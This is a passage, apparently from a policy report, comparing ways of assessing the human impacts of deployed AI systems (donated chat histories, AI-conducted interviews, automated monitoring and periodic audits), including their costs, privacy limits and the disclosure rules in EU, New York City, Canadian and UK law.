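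Companies usually recruit study participants through the product, so they can easily miss former users. Suppose 100,000 people try a chatbot and it harms 10,000 of them. If 60% of the harmed users and 20% of the others stop using it, 4,000 harmed users and 72,000 others remain. Interviewing all 76,000 would put the rate of harm at 5.3%, about half the true 10%. A larger sample would not help, since this one already includes every current user.

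### Conversations from volunteers

Donated conversations let outsiders study a chatbot without the company's cooperation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the largest such study outside Western countries. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories. Participants downloaded their records from OpenAI, and a program on their own computers removed names and contact details before the upload. The dataset contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, along with each participant's self-reported age and gender.

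The study found that personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, consistent with earlier company reports showing that most ChatGPT use is not for work. Health and wellness was the largest topic in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), while translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. Religious questions were common in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's standard list of 24 topics can put questions about symptoms and religious practice under the same heading, "practical guidance", so an assessor who saw only that heading would not know whether to interview doctors or clerics.

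Complete histories also let researchers see how the same people change over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 users, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations that a classifier labelled as mainly expressing feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and rose for 81% of the users. Because both periods cover the same users, new people joining ChatGPT cannot explain the increase, although changes in the chatbot might.

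The size of the rise is uncertain because the classifier was poor at this label, with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.78 in a check of 194 conversations. At those rates, if it labels 20% of conversations as expressive, the true share would be about 9% (20% × 0.35 ÷ 0.78). Many of the errors were conversations that mixed a personal disclosure with a practical request, such as one in which a user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A safety test that treats emotional support and medical questions as separate subjects could miss such cases.

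The volunteers were not typical of their countries. They all did paid online tasks, and two thirds were men. Anyone with something painful in their history had a reason not to take part. The study also leaves out people who use AI through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini.

Other projects cover more products. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier collections. The conversations come from 5,000 people using 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Anka Reuel, one of the Observatory's leaders, complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports.

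A study's list of products can make its coverage look broader than it is. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 paid volunteers in the US, but only about 3,000 of the 84,600 health and finance conversations analysed, less than 4%, came from Gemini. The researchers looked for signs of confusion, such as asking the same question again. These signs can identify people who know they haven't understood, but they can miss someone who confidently misreads a reply about medicines and so has no reason to ask again.

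### Interviews conducted by AI

Researchers use AI interviewers to try to combine the coverage of usage data with the depth of an interview. In Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Interviewer, Claude drafts an interview plan from the researchers' goals, and the researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each participant in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, researchers and AI tools look for common themes in the transcripts.

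For the first study, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 people recruited through websites for paid online tasks: 1,000 workers from a range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Of the 1,000 workers, 86% said AI saved them time, 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future, and 69% mentioned the social stigma of using it at work. One fact-checker kept quiet about using AI after a colleague said they hated it. People would have little reason to tell a chatbot such things while asking it to edit a document.

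The interviews also conflicted with the usage data. Of those interviewed, 65% said AI mainly helped them do a task, and 35% said it mainly did the task for them. In conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. Participants may have exaggerated their own contribution, or they may have reworked Claude's output after the chat ended. They were also different people from those in the usage data, so it is unclear from the comparison which explanation is right. Interviewing people whose conversations were also available would be a better test.

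In the second, much larger study, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people (the "81,000" of its title) over one week in December 2025. When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted from it, 81% said yes. The most common worry was unreliability, which 27% raised. About 8% had seen thinking skills weaken, in themselves or in others, and 5% had seen emotional dependence. One participant in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of a friend when the friendship was under strain, and lost the friend. This interview with a user revealed an effect on the friend, who may never have used Claude.

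There was also some indirect evidence about young people. Teachers were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to say they had personally seen thinking skills weaken, presumably in their students. Only a study of the students could show whether the teachers were right about the cause.

The study included many interviews, but its coverage was limited. Anthropic invited people with personal accounts at least two weeks old, which excluded business accounts and people who had just joined. It acknowledges that the participants were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it. About 23,000 participants were in North America and only 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times the population. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have encouraged positive answers.

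Anthropic has separately surveyed the American public, which is one way to include people who don't use Claude. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But this measures opinion, and a person can distrust AI companies without having been harmed.

### Do AI interviews match human ones?

The evidence is limited. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer and analysed 41 interviews. Both kinds of interviewer sent typed questions through the same chat program and followed the same guide, which covered times when the student had needed help with academic work.

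The AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview than human interviewers did and collected about 65% more text. Human interviewers got longer answers to each question, though this could have been chance. Two people rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. They found no clear difference, but with so few students, the true gap could be as large as three quarters of a point. Only students in the AI group skipped questions, 22 times in total. The researchers also discarded four AI interviews from the first day because the system malfunctioned.

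*AInterviewer* (2026), a paper about the software used in the experiment, reports average ratings of 3.8 for human interviews and 3.5 for AI interviews. It says the results do not indicate that AI can replace expert interviewers. The design probably favoured the AI, because the human interviewers were not experts, had to type, and could not see the students' faces. But the AI was a small model, and a leading one might have asked better questions.

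Participants have mixed opinions of AI interviews. In Anthropic's first study, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at least 5 out of 7, but satisfaction is weak evidence of depth because a pleasant interview can be shallow. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 19 of 66 respondents found the questions too generic, and 19 thought the interviewer was not sensitive enough to their answers. The paper advises against using AI interviews alone for sensitive topics, which would include many of the harms discussed here.

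The amount of text is not a much better measure of interview quality. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) analyzed 343 interview transcripts from 14 research projects and found that good answers were more likely to explain why a belief or experience mattered to the person. It argues that researchers need validated measures of quality before they can properly evaluate AI interviewers. For assessing harm, the most useful measure would be whether people mention a harm they are known to have suffered.

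### How privacy limits coverage

Companies rarely let outsiders read conversations, for good reason. Publishing summaries of groups of conversations, as Clio does, is safer, but careless summaries can still expose people. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by planting invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in 3,000 artificial conversations. Software sorted the conversations into groups and summarised each group by quoting examples. Planted details appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained them.

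The leaks fell to zero when the software dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like a personal detail. This result somewhat overstates the protection, because the filter had patterns for the kinds of text that Mehta had planted. It could easily miss a description like "the only midwife in the village". The 50 of 52 figure is also not an estimate for systems like Clio, because they paraphrase conversations instead of quoting them.

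The safeguards also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32 (41%). The remaining groups still contained 93% of the planted details, so the missing groups were mostly small. A company could truthfully report that its summaries covered more than 90% of conversations after dropping about 40% of the subjects, including the most unusual.

The effect of a minimum group size depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a company analyses 250,000 conversations and drops any group with fewer than 50. A problem that occurs in fewer than one in 5,000 conversations cannot have its own group, even though it could occur almost 20,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. If the company raises the minimum to 500, the limit becomes one in 500 conversations.

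Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially. It had given a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the outside researchers' results. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project. Higher minimums would make such links harder to find, but they would also make it easier to miss small groups. Anthropic could avoid missing them by increasing its samples in proportion, so that a minimum of 500 applied to 2.5 million conversations.

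Sharing the conversations themselves with the names removed is riskier. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in the same four countries. They removed messages in which people stated characteristics such as their age or gender, then asked a language model to infer those characteristics from the remaining messages. The model correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indian users and the gender of 89% of the men. Someone who already knows a man's job and illness can use his country and gender to narrow the search for him, though those two facts alone would not identify him.

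The model did much worse with other groups. It recognised only half of the women, 53% of the Pakistani users and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It tended to classify users as men if they discussed technical subjects and as American if they wrote fluent English. These errors matter for monitoring as well as privacy. A company might use the same kind of inference to check whether its chatbot harms some groups more than others, and the errors could make a harm that mainly affected female programmers look like a harm to men. Based on the study's figures, the model would estimate that women made up about 22% of the participants, when they made up 34%.

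Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked people, which is more accurate than guessing. But asking requires the company or researcher to collect another piece of personal information, and people who refuse to give it may differ from those who agree.

### Finding out whom each method misses

To measure these gaps, researchers would need a sample of people that did not depend on any of the methods. They could choose addresses at random, visit in person, and include extra households from groups that seldom answer surveys. Before mentioning AI, they would ask people what had happened to them in the past year, such as losing a job or stopping a medicine. With consent, they would then check medical, employment and other records to find out who had been harmed and whether an AI system was involved.

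A second team, which did not know the answers, would analyse the participants' chatbot conversations. An AI or a human, assigned at random and also unaware of the answers, would interview each participant. The table shows what the results might look like for 200 people who had been harmed.

| Group | People harmed | Harm visible in conversations | Harm mentioned in an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
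| Current users | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Former users | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Non-users | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **200** | **70 (35%)** | **80 (40%)** |

The totals are similar, but the conversations show most of the harm to current users and none of the harm to non-users. The researchers could also compare the AI and human interviewers by how many of the known harms each uncovered. They would need a larger sample to be precise. Of the 50 former users, 40% mentioned the harm, but with a sample that small, the share among all former users could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%.

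Sampling random addresses would find too few cases of some harms, so researchers would have to find some participants in other ways. To find people who do not know that AI affected them, researchers could take a random sample of applications rejected by a hiring tool, have recruiters review them, and contact the applicants who should have got an interview. They could recruit children through schools. Users of downloadable models could say in the household survey which programs they run, and some might agree to share conversations saved on their own computers.

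The household survey would also miss people who refuse to take part. The researchers could choose 200 of them and try much harder to recruit them, offering a shorter interview, a different interviewer or more money. If those who then agreed reported twice as much harm as the original participants, the survey's estimate of harm would be too low.

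## What each costs

Visiting randomly chosen homes and paying reluctant people to take part would uncover harms that the usual methods miss, but it would be expensive. An assessment's fixed costs, such as designing the study, validating its measures and getting access to data, stay much the same however many people or conversations it covers. Its marginal costs recur with each additional interview, conversation or repetition. Most of the cost of interviews is marginal, whereas automated labelling is expensive to set up but cheap to repeat.

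### Why software is cheap to repeat

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) records both kinds of cost for Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of medical appointments into entries in patients' records. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours studying 823 cases and writing guides for scoring the tool's output. The paper puts the cost at $29.50 per guide, which implies about $100 an hour and $92,000 in total. After that, testing a new version of the tool on every case cost about $3,600 in AI model fees.

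The team tested seven versions. Each test cost about $16,700, including an equal share of the clinicians' time. If the same guides were used for 70 versions, each test would cost about $4,900. A language model can write a guide for about two cents, but clinicians would still have to check the guide's quality.

Human work gets cheaper more slowly. Half of the clinicians said their time per case fell with experience, and the other half said it stayed the same. An experienced interviewer may need less preparation, but the interview itself takes just as long. AI interviewers, such as Anthropic's, largely remove this limit.

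Repeating the assessment is cheap only while the questions stay the same. To learn whether patients were following their treatment plans, the company would need new measures and would have to pay part of the fixed cost again. Hyperscribe's scores measure the quality of medical records, not what happens to patients, and the company that makes the tool led the study.

### 344 hours at Stanford

Periodic audits have fixed costs too. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) recorded the time they spent auditing two models at Stanford that predict whether a patient will die within a year. The predictions help doctors decide which patients to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. The team compared the predictions with clinicians' judgements in three departments and looked for differences by sex, age and ethnicity.

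The three audits took 344 person-hours in total, which would cost about $34,000 at $100 an hour. The 115 person-hours given in the paper's summary is the average for one department. Analysing the data took the most time. In the two departments where the team had to recruit clinicians, asking them to take part took about 24 hours and organising chocolates as a reward took another 24. Giving and recording the judgements took about nine.

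Each audit lasted eight to ten months, partly because everyone had other work and the team had to wait for replies. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours per department, about a third less than the first audit, because they could reuse their code and slides. Repeating an automated test saves a much larger share of the work.

The audit found a serious gap: one model flagged none of 13 Hispanic men in the cancer department whom doctors considered likely to die within a year. But the audit did not involve interviewing patients, and much of the data was already in a convenient format. A study of how the models affected patients' lives would probably cost more.

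To test a method for outside assessors, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, interviewed four people about a tool that labels business documents and seven about one that helps allocate housing assistance. Each interview lasted one to two hours, so the interviews alone took 11 to 22 hours. The interviewees worked on the systems or used them. None was a person in need of housing, who might have been harder to recruit. Participants mentioned the time and money such assessments require, and some suggested replacing interviews with emails. The paper gives no total cost and calls for research on the subject.

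Published total costs for HRIAs and FRIAs are scarce. Fees and travel costs vary too much to infer the price of a project like BSR's in Myanmar from its duration.

### What it costs to keep monitoring

Model fees can be very low. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Most of this pays for a small model to summarise each conversation. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes the average conversation contains 1,000 tokens (pieces of text typically a little shorter than a word). It leaves out pay for the engineers who build and maintain Clio and the staff who interpret its results.

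Staff time is often the larger expense. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) estimates that checking a set of forecasting models by hand would take 60 hours a month and cost $3,883, or about $65 an hour. An automated system would reduce this to about 12 hours. These checks concern forecast accuracy, and checking for effects on people would probably need more human judgement.

Hospital figures usually combine monitoring with other work. *FLARE* (2026) estimates that running one hospital AI tool would cost 188,338 Canadian dollars a year. About half would pay for an engineer to maintain, retrain and monitor the model, and the rest for cloud computing. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a tool for drafting medical notes. The tool had no apparent extra charge per user, but the health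 system needed a ten-person team to install it, train people and fix problems.

Monitoring also creates work when it finds a fault. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a case at UW Health, a US hospital group that uses AI to draft notes. After a change to a template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. Monitoring revealed the drop, and staff then had to redesign the template and retrain clinicians. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check at the University of Pennsylvania Health System found that an algorithm had become seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, the effort of monitoring has to be weighed against the consequences of leaving the fault in place.

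Rao and colleagues report no dollar figures, but participants in the NIST workshops described similar pressures. They said that qualified staff were hard to hire, that human review raised costs, and that long tasks carried out by AI agents put a particular strain on resources. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Another problem, according to one participant, is that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one that is exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. A company may therefore choose automated monitoring, which can start sooner, even when interviews would answer its question better.

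### A budget for one chatbot

Checking one million chatbot replies for the eight risky behaviours that Akpinar and colleagues defined requires eight million judgements. If the first-stage filter removes 97.1% of these, as it did on the WildChat conversations, 232,000 are left for the LLM judge. Three votes on each require 696,000 calls.

The price of a call depends on the model and the length of the text. The budget below assumes 1,000 tokens of input and 250 of output per call, at $2 and $8 per million tokens. Shah and colleagues give these prices for o3, an older OpenAI model. At these prices, each call costs $0.004. The hourly rates of $65 for engineers and $100 for specialists come from the studies above, and the other amounts of time are guesses. All costs in the budget are rounded to the nearest $100.

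| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring: set-up** | | **$55,700** |
| Building the system | 400 hours at $65 | $26,000 |
| Defining the behaviours | 100 hours at $100 | $10,000 |
| Human validation | Two people each label 2,959 examples, at two minutes per label | $19,700 |
| **Monitoring: each million replies** | | **$5,400** |
| First-stage filter | A flat fee | $100 |
| LLM judge | 696,000 calls at $0.004 | $2,800 |
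| Checking some of the flags | 500 replies at two minutes each | $1,700 |
| Upkeep | 12 hours at $65 | $800 |
| **Interviews: set-up** | 150 hours at $100 | **$15,000** |
| **Interviews: each study** | | **$64,000** |
| 60 interviews | Eight hours each for recruitment, interview and analysis, plus $100 for the participant | $54,000 |
| Report | 100 hours at $100 | $10,000 |

The first round of monitoring costs $61,100, compared with $79,000 for the first interview study. This difference is too small to mean much, given how many of the figures are guesses. On these assumptions, interviews would be cheaper if the company needed to talk to fewer than about 40 people, or if a single round of monitoring covered more than about seven million replies.

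The costs differ much more when the work is repeated. A second round of monitoring costs $5,400, while a second interview study costs $64,000. If the company checks a million replies every month, it will spend $120,500 in the first year. One interview study that year would cost less, but two would cost $143,000.

If the judge model cost ten times as much, the first round of monitoring would cost $86,100, making it more expensive than the first interview study. Each further round would cost about $30,400, still less than half the cost of repeating the interviews.

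The filter affects the cost more, because without it the judge alone would cost $96,000 per million replies. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study in which putting 50 questions into one prompt reduced costs by a factor of up to seventeen. Asking the judge about all eight behaviours at once could reduce the $96,000 to about $12,000 at best, but the company would have to check that the judge was still accurate.

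The filter also saves less when the behaviours are common. The judge would cost about $25,900 per million replies at the 73% reduction that Akpinar and colleagues measured on their own test data. Monitoring might therefore be most expensive for companion chatbots, where these behaviours are a particular concern.

A random sample of one million replies would usually be enough to estimate how common each behaviour was, even for a service that produced 100 million replies a day. Checking all of them with the filter and judge would cost about $290,000 a day.

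The two budgets also pay for different information: how often the eight behaviours occur, and what has happened to 60 people.

### Costs that budgets leave out

The monitoring budget pays for staff to read only 500 flagged replies. At the 1.5% rate found on WildChat, the filter and judge would flag 15,000 of every million replies. Reading them all would take 500 hours and cost $50,000, nearly as much as the 60 interviews. If half the flags were false alarms, staff would spend 250 hours a month on replies with nothing wrong. A company can avoid this expense if it only wants to track a trend, but not if it intends to help each affected user.

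Some of this work never appears as spending. Wang and Wang distinguish between the work people do, the value of their time and the cash an organisation pays out. If a nurse checks an AI system's warnings during an ordinary shift, the hospital's wage bill stays the same, but the nurse has less time for patients.

The people interviewed also give up their time. The budget includes $100 for each of them, but assessors may not pay charity workers or human rights defenders who are interviewed as part of their jobs. If 20 of the 60 interviewees worked for small charities and each gave up half a day, the charities would lose ten working days. The same few organisations may also receive requests from several companies.

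Language also affects costs. Natarajan and colleagues report that one OpenAI tokenizer split a Spanish text into 1.57 times as many tokens as the English version, while another produced 1.33 times as many. A newer or cheaper model may reduce the gap, but a company with a fixed budget might still be tempted to check fewer Spanish conversations.

The largest omission may be the harm that continues during an assessment. In the earlier example, a chatbot's bad advice about medicines rose from 30 conversations a day to 60. If the company waited for a five-month study before acting, about 4,500 more conversations would contain such advice than at the old rate. Harm also continues when monitoring is slow. About 76 extra patients would be harmed during the 19 months the hospital needed to collect enough data to detect a rise in complications.

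### The figures that organisations would have to publish

Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the system and 57% the cost of running it. Natarajan and colleagues want health systems to account for engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight as well as what they pay the vendor. To compare monitoring with interviews, organisations would need to publish:

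- the hours that each type of employee spent on set-up and on each repetition, with hourly rates
- the number of model calls, their average length and the price paid
- the number of flags, the share that were false alarms and the time staff spent on them
- the number of people interviewed, the time they gave and any payment they received
- the dates on which the assessment was proposed, approved, started and finished
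- the harms that each method found, including those that the other method missed.

The last item matters because total costs do not show what a second method would add. In the earlier example, interviewers found 20 harms and a monitoring team found 30, with 12 on both lists. If the interviews cost $80,000 and the monitoring $120,000, each method costs $4,000 per harm. But a company that already had the monitoring would pay $80,000 to find eight more harms through interviews, or $10,000 each. A company that already had the interviews would pay about $6,700 for each of the 18 harms that only monitoring found.

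## Whether findings are independent, published and acted on

A company that pays for research into the harms of its system can still withhold the findings. Critics of continuous monitoring point out that companies hold the usage data and choose which figures to release. OpenAI, for example, published estimates of how many users were in distress but did not include the error rates readers would need to check them. Critics of periodic assessment reply that the company under study often chooses the assessors, pays them and decides whether anyone else may read the report.

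An assessment can be independent in some ways but not others. BSR controlled the text of its Myanmar report, but Facebook paid for it. In the pilot study of how people work with Claude, the Stanford researchers chose the questions, but Anthropic ran the software and the researchers did not see any of the conversations. AI Forensics needed no permission to count Grok's images, but it could count only the public ones.

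### The India assessment that Facebook withheld

Facebook published the Myanmar report in full but released only a summary of its assessment of India, where it had more users than in any other country. In 2020 it commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its human rights impact there. The assessors interviewed about 40 people from civil society, universities and the press. Human rights groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, pressed the company to release the report. In July 2022 Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, published the summary, which took up a few pages of a longer document about its human rights work.

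According to the summary, Meta's platforms could be connected to hatred that incites violence, among other risks. Critics had also accused the company of favouring India's ruling party when deciding which posts to remove, but the assessment reached no conclusion on this, according to the summary. Meta said it was studying the recommendations but did not commit to carrying them out.

Meta gave security as one reason for withholding the full text. It also cited the United Nations Guiding Principles, under which a company's reporting should not endanger affected people or staff, or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. The risk to interviewees was a serious concern, since someone might identify an activist from the details of a complaint. But BSR had faced the same problem in Myanmar and solved it by keeping names confidential. Meta could also have had an independent editor remove the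 dangerous passages, then published the rest. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was protecting its interviewees, its reputation or both.

Companies withhold numbers too. Meta's survey of bullying and unwanted sexual advances on Instagram became public as a court exhibit about three years after the company conducted it. Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason to prefer one method over the other.

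### What developers report and what outsiders cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of who publishes which evaluations, and it covers AI models. It examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. For each topic, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

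Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 for how much detail they gave, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of this gap probably comes from how the team collected its sources. It included developers' reports whether or not they covered a topic, but found outside evaluations by searching for the topics, so most of those were bound to contain something relevant. The scores also don't measure the quality of the evaluations.

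The trends within companies avoid the first problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. The average for all developers recovered from 0.28 to 0.66 in the last quarter studied, but that quarter included only 11 models.

The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Others described practical obstacles, such as too few researchers and no good method for measuring some of the effects. Ten interviews are too few to establish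 how common these motives are, but people who work for developers had little reason to invent unflattering ones.

The study does not measure human impacts as defined here. It deliberately leaves out effects on people and society because those depend on how an organisation uses the model. A developer could score 3 on every topic without knowing whether anyone had stopped taking a medicine on its chatbot's advice.

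Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias by asking it questions. But Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders can't replace the developer on subjects such as labour conditions, where the facts are in the developer's records. This is relevant to deployed systems because usage data are also in the company's records. An outside evaluator can show that a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines, but usually needs the company's help to learn how many people have received it.

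### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires both continuous and periodic assessment of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. The table sets out the three main duties. A "provider" is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
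| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Assess the effects on people's rights before first use, and update the information when it is out of date | The market surveillance authority, a national regulator. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database |
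| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan | Mainly the provider, though regulators can ask for documents |
| Serious incident reporting (Article 73) | Providers | Report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if someone has died and two for the most widespread harms | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |

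These duties leave gaps. A bank has to tell the regulator the results of its FRIA but does not have to publish them, so a rejected applicant may never see them. Post-market monitoring is continuous, but it mainly checks whether a system still meets the Act's technical requirements. A lending tool could pass that check while the people it approves fall into debt. Incident reporting covers human impact more directly, since serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But it depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the system.

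A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so none of the three duties would apply to the case of the man who asked about his blood pressure tablets. However, the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, the duties to monitor high-risk systems and report incidents will have little practical effect.

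On 16 November 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on the questionnaire that deployers will have to use for the fundamental rights impact assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is also recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. It plans to turn the final version into an online tool. This should make assessments easier to compare, but it may also encourage box-ticking.

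The FRIA has no fixed timetable after the first use. Deployers have to update it when they themselves consider that something relevant has changed, such as the groups of people affected. Suppose the developer's monitoring shows that a lending tool has become less accurate for young applicants. The developer might tell the bank, and the bank might decide that this changes the risks it described. One of the Act's two kinds of assessment would then lead to an update of the other, but only because both organisations had chosen to treat the finding as important.

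### New York's annual audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and post a summary on their websites. The auditor calculates the share of applicants in each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

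Few employers posted audits or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found audits from 18 and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, some of which covered different tools but appeared in the same report. These audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although almost all of those companies use software to manage applications.

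The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a problem called "null compliance". However, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, an audit that shows discrimination could attract lawsuits, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to publish the evidence.

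This makes the published results hard to interpret. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. That might mean that most hiring tools treat groups fairly, or that employers with worse results kept them private.

Another problem is missing data, which Gerchick and colleagues found could often make the difference between meeting the four-fifths rule and violating it. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84, which satisfies the rule. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 100 of them. If they were evenly divided between men and women, and the tool selected 50 of each, the ratio would be about 0.85. If all 400 were women, it would be about 0.74, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

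The rules also give auditors wide discretion. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process. Two audits that report the same ratio may therefore have measured different things.

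Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old audit and made it difficult to follow a tool from year to year. Another audit disappeared from the website before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a proper copy. They knew of no public archive at the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law.

The agency did little to correct these problems. The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the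 city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency.

The failed calls should concern advocates of continuous monitoring too. The agency relied on complaints to decide where to look, and anyone tracking the number it received would have concluded that hiring tools caused very little trouble.

Employers in theory face fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. But such fines deter few employers if the regulator seldom notices violations. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner with a reputation for tough enforcement, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

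Even full compliance would not guarantee better treatment for applicants. The law requires employers to calculate the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. They were responding to the duty to audit and publish. It is unclear whether applicants did better or worse with the human recruiters who took over.

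New York's experience is strong evidence that a weakly enforced duty produces few published audits. It is weaker evidence about in-depth periodic assessment, because the audits contain only numbers and no one has to interview applicants.

### Canada's impact assessments

Canada's government imposed a similar duty on itself. Under a directive that took effect in 2019, federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects. The answers determine the system's impact level, from one to four, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as review by outside experts and a final decision by a human. Departments must publish the results and update them when the system's functions or scope change.

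By the spring of 2024, departments had published fewer than 20 of these assessments. At about the same time, a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed roughly 300 government uses of AI. A compliance rate can't be calculated from these two figures, because many of the listed tools make no decisions about individuals, and others were older than the directive or never went beyond a trial. Still, it would be surprising if the directive covered fewer than 20 of them. As in New York, the organisation that uses a system is the first to judge whether the rule applies.

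It is also unclear how many departments have updated their assessments. Departments complete the questionnaire before the system is in use, when they can only predict its effects. Unless someone returns to the assessment later, the published predictions go unchecked.

### What a UK committee found

Britain has no general duty of either kind. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether existing law protects people from harm by AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, describes the law as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the work, and some people who are harmed cannot obtain a remedy.

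The committee found that it is often uncertain who is legally liable after deployment, and that harms can multiply quickly because one system may affect very many people. Developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to find or prevent a fault. The report also considers whether regulators have enough money and technical expertise. People are often unaware that AI has affected them, which limits what complaints and interviews can reveal.

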